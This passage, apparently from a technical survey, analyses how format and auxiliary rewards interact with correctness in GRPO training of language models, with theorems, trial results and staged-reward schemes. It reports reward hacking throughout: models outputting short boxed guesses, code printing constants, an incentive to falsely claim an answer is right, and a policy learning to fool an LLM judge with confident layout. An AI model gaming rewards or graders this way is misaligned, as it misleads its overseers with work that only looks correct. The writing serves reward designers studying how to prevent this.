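Both actions earn f(1,1) with probability η, so that part cancels. In the remaining cases a₁ always earns the credit for one reward, while a₂ earns it only with probability ρ. a₁ therefore has the higher expected reward whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η at 0.1, ρ at 0.9 and one point for each reward, a₁ earns 1.10 on average and a₂ earns 1.01. Yet a₁ is right only 10 per cent of the time, and a₂ is right 91 per cent of the time.

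Theorem 1 in the paper states that, under these conditions, GRPO drives the probability of a₁ to 1 from any starting policy. The theorem also requires that earning an additional reward never lowers the combined reward, and that earning one reward gives a higher combined reward than earning none. The proof uses the fact that raising a rollout's reward never lowers its advantage when the rest of the group is fixed. The easy behaviour therefore has a higher average advantage than the attempt at every stage.

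Accuracy can still improve at first. In one calculation, Li and colleagues start the policy with probabilities of 0.5 for a₀, 0.05 for a₁ and 0.45 for a₂. The attempt becomes more likely while there are worthless responses to replace, then gradually loses probability to the easy behaviour, a₁, which reaches a probability of 0.99 after 10,235 updates.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit under the average update in this small model, without clipping or a KL penalty. In one calculation with η at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, the takeover took a million updates, and a real run might stop long before that.

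The theorem also does not cover sums with unequal weights. Li and colleagues study these numerically for the case where no response can earn both rewards. If training subtracts only the group mean, the model learns to attempt the task as long as the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is less than ρ, the fraction of attempts that succeed. Auxiliary and primary weights of 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore safe on prompts where more than 11 per cent of attempts succeed. Under standard GRPO with ρ = 0.3, the safe limit for this ratio is 0.21 from a favourable start, but even 0.001 is too high from an unfavourable one. With ρ = 0.2, a ratio of 0.001 is too high from either start. A training set that mixes easy and hard prompts may therefore have no safe weight.

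Whether the takeover counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer values. If only the primary reward matters, the takeover is reward hacking whenever ρ, the share of attempts that succeed, is above zero. If the auxiliary reward also has value, and the true weights of the two rewards are w_P and w_A, it is reward hacking only when ρw_P > w_A. For example, with true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the easy behaviour is the better choice on a prompt where 5 per cent of attempts succeed, because 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is less than 0.1.

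For format rewards, the most important assumption is that a failed attempt earns nothing (last row of the table), but a failed maths solution can still have perfect tags. If every attempt in the example above were well formed, a₂ would earn 1.91 on average against 1.10 for a₁, so training would favour the attempt. A high compatibility η doesn't describe this case, because η is also the chance that the easy behaviour gives a right answer. The theorem therefore applies best to format rewards when a serious attempt risks losing the format credit, as when a long search reaches the length limit before finishing.

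### Why hard questions favour format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, reach a related conclusion by calculating how a format reward changes the reasoning that comes before an answer. They consider a reward of α for a right answer, β for a well-formed wrong answer and γ for a malformed one, and assume that every right answer is well formed. The policy gradient then pulls the reasoning towards two targets:

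- reasoning that leads to right answers, with strength (α − β) × P(right)
- reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with strength (β − γ) × P(well formed)

Suppose a correct, well-formed answer earns 1, a well-formed but wrong answer earns 0.1, and a malformed answer earns 0, and that 90 per cent of answers are well formed. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the pull towards correct answers has strength 0.45 and the pull towards good format has strength 0.09. If only 1 per cent of its answers are correct, the pull towards correct answers falls to 0.009, while the pull towards good format stays at 0.09, ten times as strong.

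These strengths overstate the problem for a model that has already learned the format. If every line of reasoning is equally likely to end in a well-formed answer, the second target is the model's current reasoning, so the pull towards it changes nothing. Format credit distorts the reasoning only when some ways of reasoning produce more format errors than others. Long searches and proofs probably produce more, because they are more likely to reach the length limit.

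A negative reward for wrong answers doesn't remove the bias, because only the differences between the three rewards matter. Pang and colleagues' format-first gate gives 2, −1.5 and −2, so every wrong answer gets a negative reward. The differences are 3.5 and 0.5. On the question with 1 per cent accuracy, the pull towards format (0.45) is still about 13 times the pull towards right answers (0.035). Setting β equal to γ, as a content-first gate does, removes the pull towards format.

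Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that keeps format credit, though they did not test it in training. It divides the correctness part of the reward by the share of right answers and the format part by the share of well-formed ones. On a question with one right answer in eight rollouts, the correctness part becomes eight times as large. If a group has no right answer, only the format part remains, so the correction fails where the bias is worst.

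Even without a format reward, GRPO gives less weight to learning from hard questions. For right-or-wrong rewards, Zhou and colleagues find that the strength of the pull towards right answers is

√(P(right) / (1 − P(right))).

This is 1 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.10 at 1 per cent. Without the division by the standard deviation, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.01. The division therefore increases the influence of hard questions relative to easier ones, but hard questions still have much less influence.

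### Trust-anchored gating

The method that Li and colleagues propose, trust-anchored gating, gives auxiliary credit only to responses that earn the primary reward, which they call the anchor. With content as the anchor and format as the only auxiliary reward, the formula is

R = C × (1 + λF) / (1 + λ).

The parameter λ sets how much correct format adds to a right answer. At λ = 0.25, a right answer in the wrong format earns 1/1.25 = 0.8, and a right answer in the correct format earns 1.25/1.25 = 1. Lin and colleagues used this same rule for their search agent. At λ = 1, the value used in the main trials below, the two rewards are 0.5 and 1.

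In the three-action model, a second theorem shows that this reward drives the probability of the attempt to 1 for any positive λ and any starting policy, as long as attempts sometimes succeed and η is below 1. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward always has the lowest reward in its group, so it never gets a positive advantage.

The full method also chooses the anchor automatically. It trains a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps, measures how far each copy has moved from the original, and picks the reward that caused the smallest change. A reward with an easy shortcut is expected to move the policy further, towards responses it used to produce very rarely. The method picked correctness in every setting tested.

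The rule could choose the wrong anchor when the two rewards are format and content. If the starting model already passes the format check 95 per cent of the time, training on format alone will hardly change it, and the rule may choose format as the anchor, which would create a format-first gate. Developers usually know that content matters more, so they can set the anchor themselves and skip the extra runs.

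### Trials with brevity and negative answers

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on difficult maths problems for 500 steps. They combined a reward for correctness with one of two auxiliary rewards, either for responses under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer. The second auxiliary reward was deliberately flawed and conflicted with correctness on about 95 per cent of the problems.

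The table gives pass@4, the proportion of test problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
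| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gated, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum and brevity, both models learned to skip the working and write a boxed guess in about nine tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored higher than before training, probably because the untrained model averaged 497 tokens and often reached the 512-token limit before answering.

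Reducing the auxiliary weight to 0.1 worked in only one of the four columns, the negative-answer reward with the larger model. Li and colleagues also tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same reward and the smaller model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative. A KL penalty didn't help either. At a coefficient of 0.01 the models collapsed anyway, and at 1 they barely learned anything.

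The minimum of two binary scores equals their product, so this rule gives no credit for brevity alone. It failed because it also gives no credit for a long right answer. When the model rarely solves a problem in under 200 tokens, a short lucky guess can be the easiest way to earn any reward. The rule could fail the same way with tags if most right answers are malformed. The gate still gives 0.5 for a long right answer, so long reasoning can still earn reward.

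The Lagrangian run used an adjustable multiplier like the one described earlier for format targets, with the auxiliary reward's target set at 50 per cent. Once the model passed the target, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. Accuracy did not recover, presumably because the model was by then producing almost nothing but guesses, which left the correctness reward with no careful solutions to reinforce. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the damage from an auxiliary reward will end once the reward is removed.

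MO-GRPO is a form of per-channel normalization that adds the two normalized scores with equal weight and omits GDPO's batch step. The theorem doesn't cover it, but in numerical calculations with groups of eight and ρ at 0.9, it selects the easy behaviour when η is below 0.18. Above that, the outcome can depend on the starting policy. MO-GRPO collapsed in all four columns, so normalizing each score separately doesn't protect against a shortcut. Subtracting only the mean from the equally weighted sum also failed in all four.

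### What the gate preserved

The gated models were nearly as accurate as those trained on correctness alone, and their responses were 33 to 44 per cent shorter under the brevity reward. The choice of λ made little difference. For the smaller model trained with the brevity reward, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 per cent as λ went from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0 per cent when trained on correctness alone and 11.9 per cent with the equal sum.

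Even with the gate, the model gave short responses to problems it could not solve briefly. At λ = 1, about 39 per cent of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong, compared with 7 per cent after training on correctness alone. These responses received no reward, so the model probably generalised from problems where short solutions worked. Since overall accuracy fell by only about three points, most of the short wrong answers seem to have replaced longer wrong ones.

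In a programming trial, programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds earned the auxiliary reward. Compared with training on correctness alone, training on the equally weighted sum of the two rewards reduced pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350 for the larger model and from 0.325 to 0.096 for the smaller one. Some programs printed a constant without reading the input. With the gated reward, the larger model scored 0.595 and the smaller one 0.355, and their programs ran somewhat faster than with correctness alone.

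Results with other models were less uniform. With Llama-3.1-8B and a brevity reward, the equal sum gave accuracy between 55 and 62 per cent, close to the gate's 62.7 per cent, while rewarding correctness alone gave 76.6 per cent. For that model, rewarding short answers caused most of the loss in accuracy, and the rule for combining the rewards mattered much less.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a much longer response limit of 4,096 tokens finished at 57.9 per cent with the brevity reward and the equal sum, 66.3 per cent with the gate and 70.8 per cent with correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward and the equal sum, it kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4 per cent.

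### Whether tags cause the same failure

Li and colleagues tested rewards based on brevity, the sign of the answer and running time, none of which is a format score. All three conflict with correctness more than tags do. A negative answer is wrong on most problems, and a short response may leave no room for the working. Tags take up a few tokens and are compatible with any answer, so these trials don't show that an additive format reward will ruin ordinary maths training.

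Other evidence suggests that it often won't. Accuracy rose under additive rewards for both R1-Zero and the Qwen2.5-3B model that Liang and colleagues trained.

The additive run that Lin and colleagues describe is the strongest evidence on the other side. The search task helps explain the difference, because a forced answer earns format credit that an unfinished search loses. In the worked example, if searches produced a well-formed answer 95 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent, with the same accuracy, a search would earn 1.15 and a guess 1.05, so even equal weights would favour searching.

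The drop in tool use in *FrameThinker* fits this explanation. The conditioned length reward that Liu and colleagues tested is weaker evidence about tags, because rewarding length, like rewarding brevity, can conflict with the task.

Lin and colleagues' result supports using strict gating for agents whose serious attempts are long and often unfinished. They conclude more generally that reinforcement learning will always exploit the weakest signal in a reward, and that strict gating is necessary. One comparison on one search agent can't support such a general claim, and the successful runs with additive rewards count against it.

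Developers can check for this risk before training by comparing how often serious attempts and quick guesses pass the format check in a sample of the starting model's responses. If the rates are similar, a small additive format reward is unlikely to cause a collapse. If serious attempts fail much more often, a content-first gate is safer.

### The cost of the gate

The main drawback of a content-first gate is that groups with no right answer provide no signal. If 5 per cent of rollouts are right, 66 per cent of groups of eight will have no right answer, as will 44 per cent of groups of 16 and 19 per cent of groups of 32.

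Larger groups require many more tool calls from a search agent. Lin and colleagues used 16 questions and eight rollouts per question, for 128 searches per step. At 5 per cent accuracy, the model would learn nothing from about 85 of those searches. In a sample of their questions, a search took 27 tool calls on average, so each step would waste roughly 2,300 calls. They filtered out the hardest questions, which reduces this waste, but the agent then never practises on them.

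The model also learns format slowly under the gate. GRPO can compare a well-formed right answer with a malformed one only if the group contains both. At 20 per cent accuracy, only half of groups of eight contain two or more right answers. A lone right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.8 (malformed) or 1 (well-formed), so the two cases are reinforced equally.

For these reasons, the gate works best when the model already knows the format and sometimes solves the training questions. With other models, developers can give format credit early in training and add the gate later, but the failed Lagrangian runs suggest that they should add it before the model starts guessing routinely.

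## Introducing the rewards in stages

A staged reward changes during training according to a set rule. For example, it might give credit for format until the model has learned the format, then switch to a content-first gate. The designer has to decide which reward comes first, what triggers the change, and whether the first reward then stays, shrinks or disappears. The trigger can be a number of training steps, a pass rate measured on held-out prompts, or a plateau in the reward.

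### Format first

Starting with the format reward makes most sense when a format error stops the model from attempting the task. A search agent that writes its query outside the required tags gets no search results, so its answer is poor evidence of how well it could use them.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, used this order to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. In the first stage the reward ignored the answer:

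R₁ = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × F

S is 1 if the model searches at least once, and F is 1 if its tags, queries and answer have the required form. The model could therefore earn the full point with a meaningless query followed by a well-formed wrong answer. The stage lasted only one pass through 350 questions, so the model had little time to learn to do this.

The second stage used 8,148 questions. It dropped the search reward and turned the format reward into a penalty:

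R₂ = O − 2 × (1 − F)

O is the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "Eiffel Tower" and the model answers "Eiffel Tower in Paris", O is 4/6, or 0.67.

The first stage makes this strict penalty tolerable. A perfect answer in the wrong format scores −1, which is lower than the 0 given to a wrong answer in the right format. If 20 per cent of responses are correct, wrong answers in the right format score above the average whenever more than 10 per cent of responses are malformed.

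A judge model marked 75.0 per cent of the Qwen model's answers correct on HotpotQA, one of the two datasets used in training. The best competing system, built on GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.6 per cent. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of staging, because the competing system searches through many possible solutions when it answers and differs in much more than the order of its rewards.

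Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LAZYMEM*, switched at a measured pass rate instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prepare old chat messages for another model that answers a question about them. It reads up to eight messages at a time, decides whether to keep or drop each one, and shortens those it keeps. The output must be a JSON list with one decision per message. The reward is

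R = V × [(1 − λ) × D + λ × Q]

V is 1 if the output is valid and 0 otherwise. D scores the decisions against the dataset's labels for the messages that contain the evidence:

D = 0.915 × (share of evidence kept) + 0.085 × (share of other messages dropped)

If a batch of messages contains only one of the two kinds, D is the share of correct decisions. Q is the average quality of the kept messages. A judge model gives each one 0, 1 or 2 for faithfulness to the original and 0, 1 or 2 for usefulness, and the sum divided by 4 is the message's quality. An unfaithful message gets a quality of 0, however useful it looks.

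Training starts with λ at 0, so the judge has no effect. Once more than 99 per cent of outputs on the validation set are valid, λ rises to 0.5 and stays there. The format gate and the decision score apply throughout.

Yu and colleagues delay using the judge partly to avoid running it on output that does not parse. This saves little, because supervised fine-tuning had already raised validity to about 96 per cent, and software can skip the judge for invalid outputs anyway. Making no judge calls in the first phase saves more.

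The switch also changes which response scores highest when a prompt contains no evidence. Half of the training prompts are like this, and the right decision for them is to drop every message. That earns 1 in the first phase but only 0.5 in the second, because Q is 0 when the model keeps nothing. If the model instead keeps one useless message out of eight and copies it faithfully, D is 0.875, Q is 0.5 and the total is 0.69. Keeping one irrelevant message therefore scores higher than keeping none, though each further one lowers the score. The trained model passed on only 213 tokens per question on average, so it did not learn to keep everything.

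Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 73 to 85 per cent on 100 test questions. The experiments compare the resulting model with the fine-tuned one, but not with a model trained with the judge's score from the start, so it's unclear whether waiting for 99 per cent validity before adding that score helped.

### Content first

Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Lucy*, reversed the order for a web search model with 1.7 billion parameters. The first stage was meant to teach correct answers and tool use, and the second to perfect the format. With C at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first reward was

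R₁ = C × log(1.001 + C × b)

where b is a weighted sum of five other scores:

b = 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × concise thinking + 0.1 × valid tags + 3.0 × visits

The visits score rises with the number of pages that the model opens per search, and is −0.5 if it searches more often than it opens pages. If the tags are invalid, b is fixed at −0.5. When the first stage stopped improving, Dao and colleagues switched to a product:

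R₂ = C × (perfect format) × (valid tags)

The table shows both rewards, calculated with natural logarithms. Unless a row gives different values, the model opens two pages per search and every other score is 1.

| Response | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Right, everything in order | 1.31 | 1 |
| Right, format score 0 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Right, invalid tags | −0.69 | 0 |
| Right, more searches than page visits | −2.29 | 1 |
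| Wrong, any format | 0 | 0 |

In the first stage designed by Dao and colleagues, a wrong answer can't earn anything for good behaviour, as intended, but a right answer can score well below a wrong one. In a group with several wrong answers and one right answer that took too many searches, training would favour the wrong answers. If b falls below −1.001, the logarithm is undefined, so the software presumably limits b somewhere.

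The first stage also gives the model very little incentive to improve its format, because the format score changes the reward by only 0.05 in the table. After the switch, a right answer earns a reward only if its format is perfect. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time but only a fifth of its right answers have perfect format, 8 per cent of responses earn a reward and about half of all groups of eight contain no rewarded response.

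With web access, Lucy correctly answered 78.3 per cent of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Dao and colleagues report only this final score, so the contribution of each stage is unknown.

Introducing the content reward first is reasonable when the grader can already parse most of the model's answers and the remaining format errors are cosmetic. It is harder to justify if invalid tags prevent a search or keep the grader from finding the answer, because the content score then depends on format from the start of training.

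### Keeping, reducing or dropping the first reward

Experiments with fixed weights suggest why a designer might reduce the format reward over time. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) varied the format weight while training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to search. Larger weights made the training reward converge faster, but the final model did worse if the weight was too small or much too large. Starting with a high weight and lowering it might combine fast learning with a better final model, but the study kept the weight constant within each run. The study also tested a reward for retrieving relevant documents, and increasing it made the final model worse. This reward differs from the half-point that Song and colleagues gave for searching at all, and no run removed it partway through training.

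*ToolRL* (2025) describes two ways of changing the balance for models that call software tools. The abrupt version cuts the correctness reward to a third of its normal size for a set number of steps, leaving the format reward unchanged. It then restores the correctness reward and halves the format reward. The weight of format relative to correctness therefore drops sixfold in one step, from three times its normal value to half. With the ranges in NVIDIA's tool-calling trial, where correctness spanned six points and format one, the ratio of format to correctness would go from 1:2 to 1:12.

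The gradual version starts with format and correctness on equal scales. The format range is

[−2 + p, 2 − p]

If p runs from 0 to 1 over training, the format range shrinks from four points to two, while the correctness range grows. No single step changes the reward much, so the designer doesn't have to find the right moment to switch. However, the schedule moves forward even if the model has not learned the format.

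Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, removed the format reward completely, but did so gradually. Their model looks at an image, writes down the relevant facts as short statements, and answers a question. It then answers again from the statements alone. One advantage, A_full, comes from the format and the first answer, and another, A_facts, from the second answer and the length of the statements. At step t they combined the two as

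A = (1 − w) × A_full + w × A_facts, with w = min(1, t / T)

If the warm-up length T is 200 steps, format and the first answer have three-quarters of the weight at step 50 and none from step 200 onward. Training still favors keeping the format to some extent, because the second answer depends on statements that the software must find in the first response.

The content score can also change. *MATCH* (2026) describes an earlier method, Tool-Zero, that varies how strictly it scores the parts of a tool call as training proceeds.

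Dropping a reward can undo what it taught. Han and colleagues, whose models write an answer, a critique and, if necessary, a revision, used this reward in their first stage:

R₁ = 0.1 × F + C_first + J

C_first is 1 if the first answer is right, and J is 1 if the critique judges that answer correctly. The first stage's updates left out the revision. The second stage trained the model on the whole response, and replaced C_first with the correctness of the final answer and J with a score for revising. That score is 0 if the model doesn't revise, −0.1 if it corrects a wrong answer, −0.3 if it tries to correct one and fails, and −0.5 if it revises an answer that was already right.

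The second stage thus gives no direct credit for an honest critique. If the first answer is wrong and the model has a chance p of fixing it, admitting the error and revising gives an average reward of 0.9p − 0.3(1 − p), excluding the format reward. Calling the answer right and stopping gives 0. Admitting the error therefore gives a higher average reward only if p is above 25 per cent, so on hard questions the model does better by falsely claiming success. During the first stage, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's critiques rose from 71.7 to 87.1 per cent. Han and colleagues do not report this figure for the second stage, where a decline would be most likely.

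### Comparisons with a single stage

The 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score reached 43.9 after the first stage and 48.0 after the second. Further training often raises scores regardless of the order in which rewards are introduced, so testing whether staging helps requires a comparison run that uses the same rewards from the start. Han and colleagues trained a single-stage version that scored lower than the staged models, but they rewarded it only for the final answer. The staged models may have done better because they were also rewarded for format, critiques and revisions.

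*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison. It trained models to use tools on visual questions, first with rewards for using the tools and then with a reward for accuracy alone. The comparison runs skipped the first stage but used the same data, prompts and accuracy objective. With accuracy alone, the model made about one tool call per question, and adding a bonus for tool use raised this only modestly. The model trained in stages made three to five calls, even though the second stage did not reward them. This is good evidence that a behaviour can persist after its reward is removed, at least when it remains useful. However, the call rates alone don't show that answers improved.

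The same experiments suggest that gating too early reduces exploration. When the first stage gave credit for tool use only in connection with the answer, the model learned to make few tool calls. It explored more when tool credit that did not depend on the answer was added.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, tested each stage alone and both together. Their models answer questions from supplied documents, cite them, and should refuse if the documents don't contain the answer. The first stage used 300 answerable questions and the reward

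R₁ = T + F × (1 + E + K)

T is the fraction of the four required tags that appear exactly once, and F is 1 if the whole format is correct. E adds 0.5 for each statement that contains a right answer, and K adds 0.5 if that statement's citation is correct and subtracts 0.5 if it isn't. A well-formed response earns 2 points if its answer is wrong and 3 if it contains one right statement with a correct citation.

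The second stage used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and added a refusal score inside the brackets. This score gave up to 1 point for refusing an unanswerable question and 0.5 for attempting an answerable one. The format rewards stayed the same in both stages, so the experiment tests the order in which the model learns two content skills.

The table shows results on ExpertQA, a dataset the models did not train on. The score averages measures of correct answers, justified refusals and accurate citations.

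| Model | Stage one only | Stage two only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.95 | 43.24 | 46.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.83 | 44.46 | 52.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 28.85 | 30.59 | 47.06 |

On the three datasets used for training, using both stages beat using the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons. Using both stages meant training on 300 more questions, an increase of 10 per cent, but these seem unlikely to explain Llama's 16-point gain.

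Most of that gain came from refusals, although the first stage contained nothing to refuse. Refusal credit depends on correct format, so the model may have improved because it had already learned the format and could earn that credit from the start of the second stage. Sim and colleagues did not test this. A first stage that trained only format would show whether practice in answering also mattered.

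*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) kept the content reward the same and changed the task. The model first learned to write missing facts for a separate, frozen model that answered the question, then learned to answer by itself. The format reward changed with the task to match the new output. On the three datasets used for training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.1 per cent with this method and 27.1 per cent with ordinary GRPO when both models reasoned before answering. This supports the two-task method, but it doesn't show whether a model should learn a given format early or late, because the required format changed between tasks.

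| Scheme | Earlier reward | Later reward | One-stage comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Searching and format | Answer, with a format penalty | None in the main results |
| Yu and colleagues | Decisions, behind a format gate | Judge's score added | None |
| Dao and colleagues | Right answers, adjusted for behaviour | Right answers in perfect format | None |
| Han and colleagues | Format, first answer, critique | Format, final answer, revision | Yes, but with fewer rewards |
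| *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* | Tool use | Accuracy | Yes, without the first stage |
| Sim and colleagues | Format, answers, citations | Refusals added | Yes, with slightly less data |
| Ying and colleagues | Answers through another model | Direct answers | Yes, ordinary GRPO |

None of these comparisons changes only the order of the format and content rewards, so the main support for introducing format first is the argument that some tasks can't begin without it.

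### Potential-based reward shaping

A designer may want to give credit for format as a stepping stone, without changing which policy is best in the end. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this is possible in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, which reflects how promising the state is. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. When the model moves from state s to state s′, the training software adds this term to the reward:

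γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and training for language models often sets it to 1. The model gains credit by reaching a promising state and gives it back on leaving. Over two steps, the added terms are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's potential cancels, as the potentials of all intermediate states do in a response of any length. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt gets the same addition, so the added rewards don't change which policy is best.

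Suppose a model can choose to write a tagged plan before it answers. It answers correctly 50 per cent of the time with the plan and 60 per cent without it. The designer cares only about correct answers, which earn a reward of 1, but wants to give a reward of 0.2 for the plan.

| First step | Right answers only | Bonus of 0.2 on the finished response | Potential of 0.2 after the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
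| Tagged plan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.5 |
| No plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the ordinary bonus, writing the plan earns more reward on average, even though it leads to fewer right answers. Under potential-based shaping, the model receives 0.2 after writing the plan and loses 0.2 when it finishes, so the choices rank as they did without the bonus. An ordinary format bonus is equivalent to giving finished responses with the tags a potential of 0.2. The total shaping reward then varies between responses to the same prompt, so the original ranking is no longer guaranteed.

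Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added term is safe in every environment. In one of their examples, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

Despite this guarantee, potential-based shaping would have no effect in standard GRPO. It adds the same term to the reward of every response to a prompt, and that term cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages stay the same. Shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm gives separate credit to separate steps, for example with a second network that estimates the value of a half-finished response.

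Shaping is also unsuitable if the finished output needs the format, because the format is then part of the goal and belongs in the reward itself. A temporary format reward is a cruder alternative to shaping. Once it is removed, the best policy is the one that maximizes the remaining reward, but training may never find that policy, as in the failed Lagrangian runs.

### A schedule from 20 to 95 per cent

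Suppose a model formats 20 per cent of its responses correctly and answers 30 per cent of questions correctly, with the two independent of each other. A lenient parser can read an answer whether or not the response is well formed. Training starts with the reward 0.3F + 0.7C, where F scores format and C scores correctness. It switches to the content-first gate C × (0.8 + 0.2F) when 95 per cent of responses to held-out prompts are well formed. The table holds accuracy at 30 per cent so that only format and the reward change. The model can learn format from a group of responses only if the group's rewards distinguish a well-formed response from a malformed one that is otherwise equally good.

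| Point in training | Correct format | Groups of eight that can teach format | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | at most 83% | 0.27 |
| Early | 50% | at most 99% | 0.36 |
| Later | 80% | at most 83% | 0.45 |
| Just before the switch | 95% | at most 34% | 0.50 |
| Just after the switch | 95% | 10% | 0.30 |

The last few percentage points of format compliance take longest to gain because malformed responses become rare. At the 99 per cent threshold that Yu and colleagues used, only 8 per cent of groups of eight responses would contain a malformed one. A lower threshold saves time, and a maximum number of steps prevents a faulty format check from keeping the run in the first stage indefinitely.

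A single measurement can also trigger the switch too early. If the true rate is 93 per cent, about one in six samples of 200 responses will have a rate of at least 95 per cent. Requiring two passes in a row, on fresh samples, makes this much less likely.

The share of correctly formatted responses may fall after the switch. The gate can now compare formats in only about one group in ten, and training reinforces a group's only right answer even if it is malformed. One remedy is to restore some format credit if the share falls below 90 per cent. Setting this threshold lower than the one for the switch stops the reward from flipping back and forth.

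The KL penalty can add to the decline if its reference is the original model, which used the format only 20 per cent of the time, because it then pulls the policy back toward malformed output. Yu and colleagues used their fine-tuned model as the reference, so the penalty helps to preserve the format. In this schedule, replacing the reference with a copy of the model saved at the switch would have a similar effect.

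Reduced exploration is harder to see, because accuracy may look normal. If each response has an independent 30 per cent chance of being right, about 94 per cent of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. A model that has become repetitive might have the same accuracy but always get the same 30 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong. All the responses in a group would then get the same content reward, leaving no differences to learn from. The share of mixed groups is therefore worth checking before the switch, along with the number of tool calls and the length of responses. If these have fallen sharply, an earlier checkpoint may be a better starting point for the second stage.

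The average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.30 at the switch, although the model has not changed. GRPO compares responses within a group under the same reward, so the drop does no harm by itself. But PPO's value network still predicts about 0.50, so most responses will earn less than predicted until it adjusts. Training that network alone for a few batches avoids the problem. Any software that saves the checkpoint with the highest reward would also keep the one from just before the switch and discard everything the model learned in the second stage.

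## When a model or a rubric grades the content

A content-first gate gives format credit only to correct answers, so it needs a way to identify them. An answer key is enough for 17 × 24, but essays, proofs and loosely worded factual answers need a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Either may use a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry part of the score. Layout and tone can influence both kinds of grader, so a wrong answer can earn the content score because it is well presented.

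Suppose a policy answers 10 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of plainly written wrong ones. The average content score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers that have headings and a confident summary, adopting that style raises the average to 0.37. The policy would have to answer 34 per cent of questions correctly to reach the same average in the plain style. Setting the format weight to zero doesn't help, because the layout raises the content score itself.

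### A judge that preferred headings

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case of this. The project trained each of four models under four reward mixtures, for 16 runs. One mixture used only factual questions from HotpotQA, with GPT-4o as judge. The judge had the reference answer and a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a verdict of "correct" and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also scored the trained models on SimpleQA questions, which they had not seen in training.

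The Qwen3-4B run with this mixture stayed near 5 per cent on SimpleQA for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its judged accuracy rose to about 95 per cent, and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30 to 95 per cent. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar pattern.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. The table shows the results for 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

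| Qwen3-4B on 150 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 8 (5.3%) | 47 (31.3%) |
| Contained the reference answer | 12 (8.0%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| Accepted and contained it | 7 | 7 |
| Accepted without it | 1 | 40 |

The judge accepted 39 more responses after training, and all the increase came from responses without the reference answer. The post's summary says that 6.7 per cent of "correct" responses contained the reference, but its table shows that this is the share of all responses. Among accepted responses, the share is 15 per cent. Su doesn't explain why the training curve reached 95 per cent when the figure in this sample is 31.3 per cent, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

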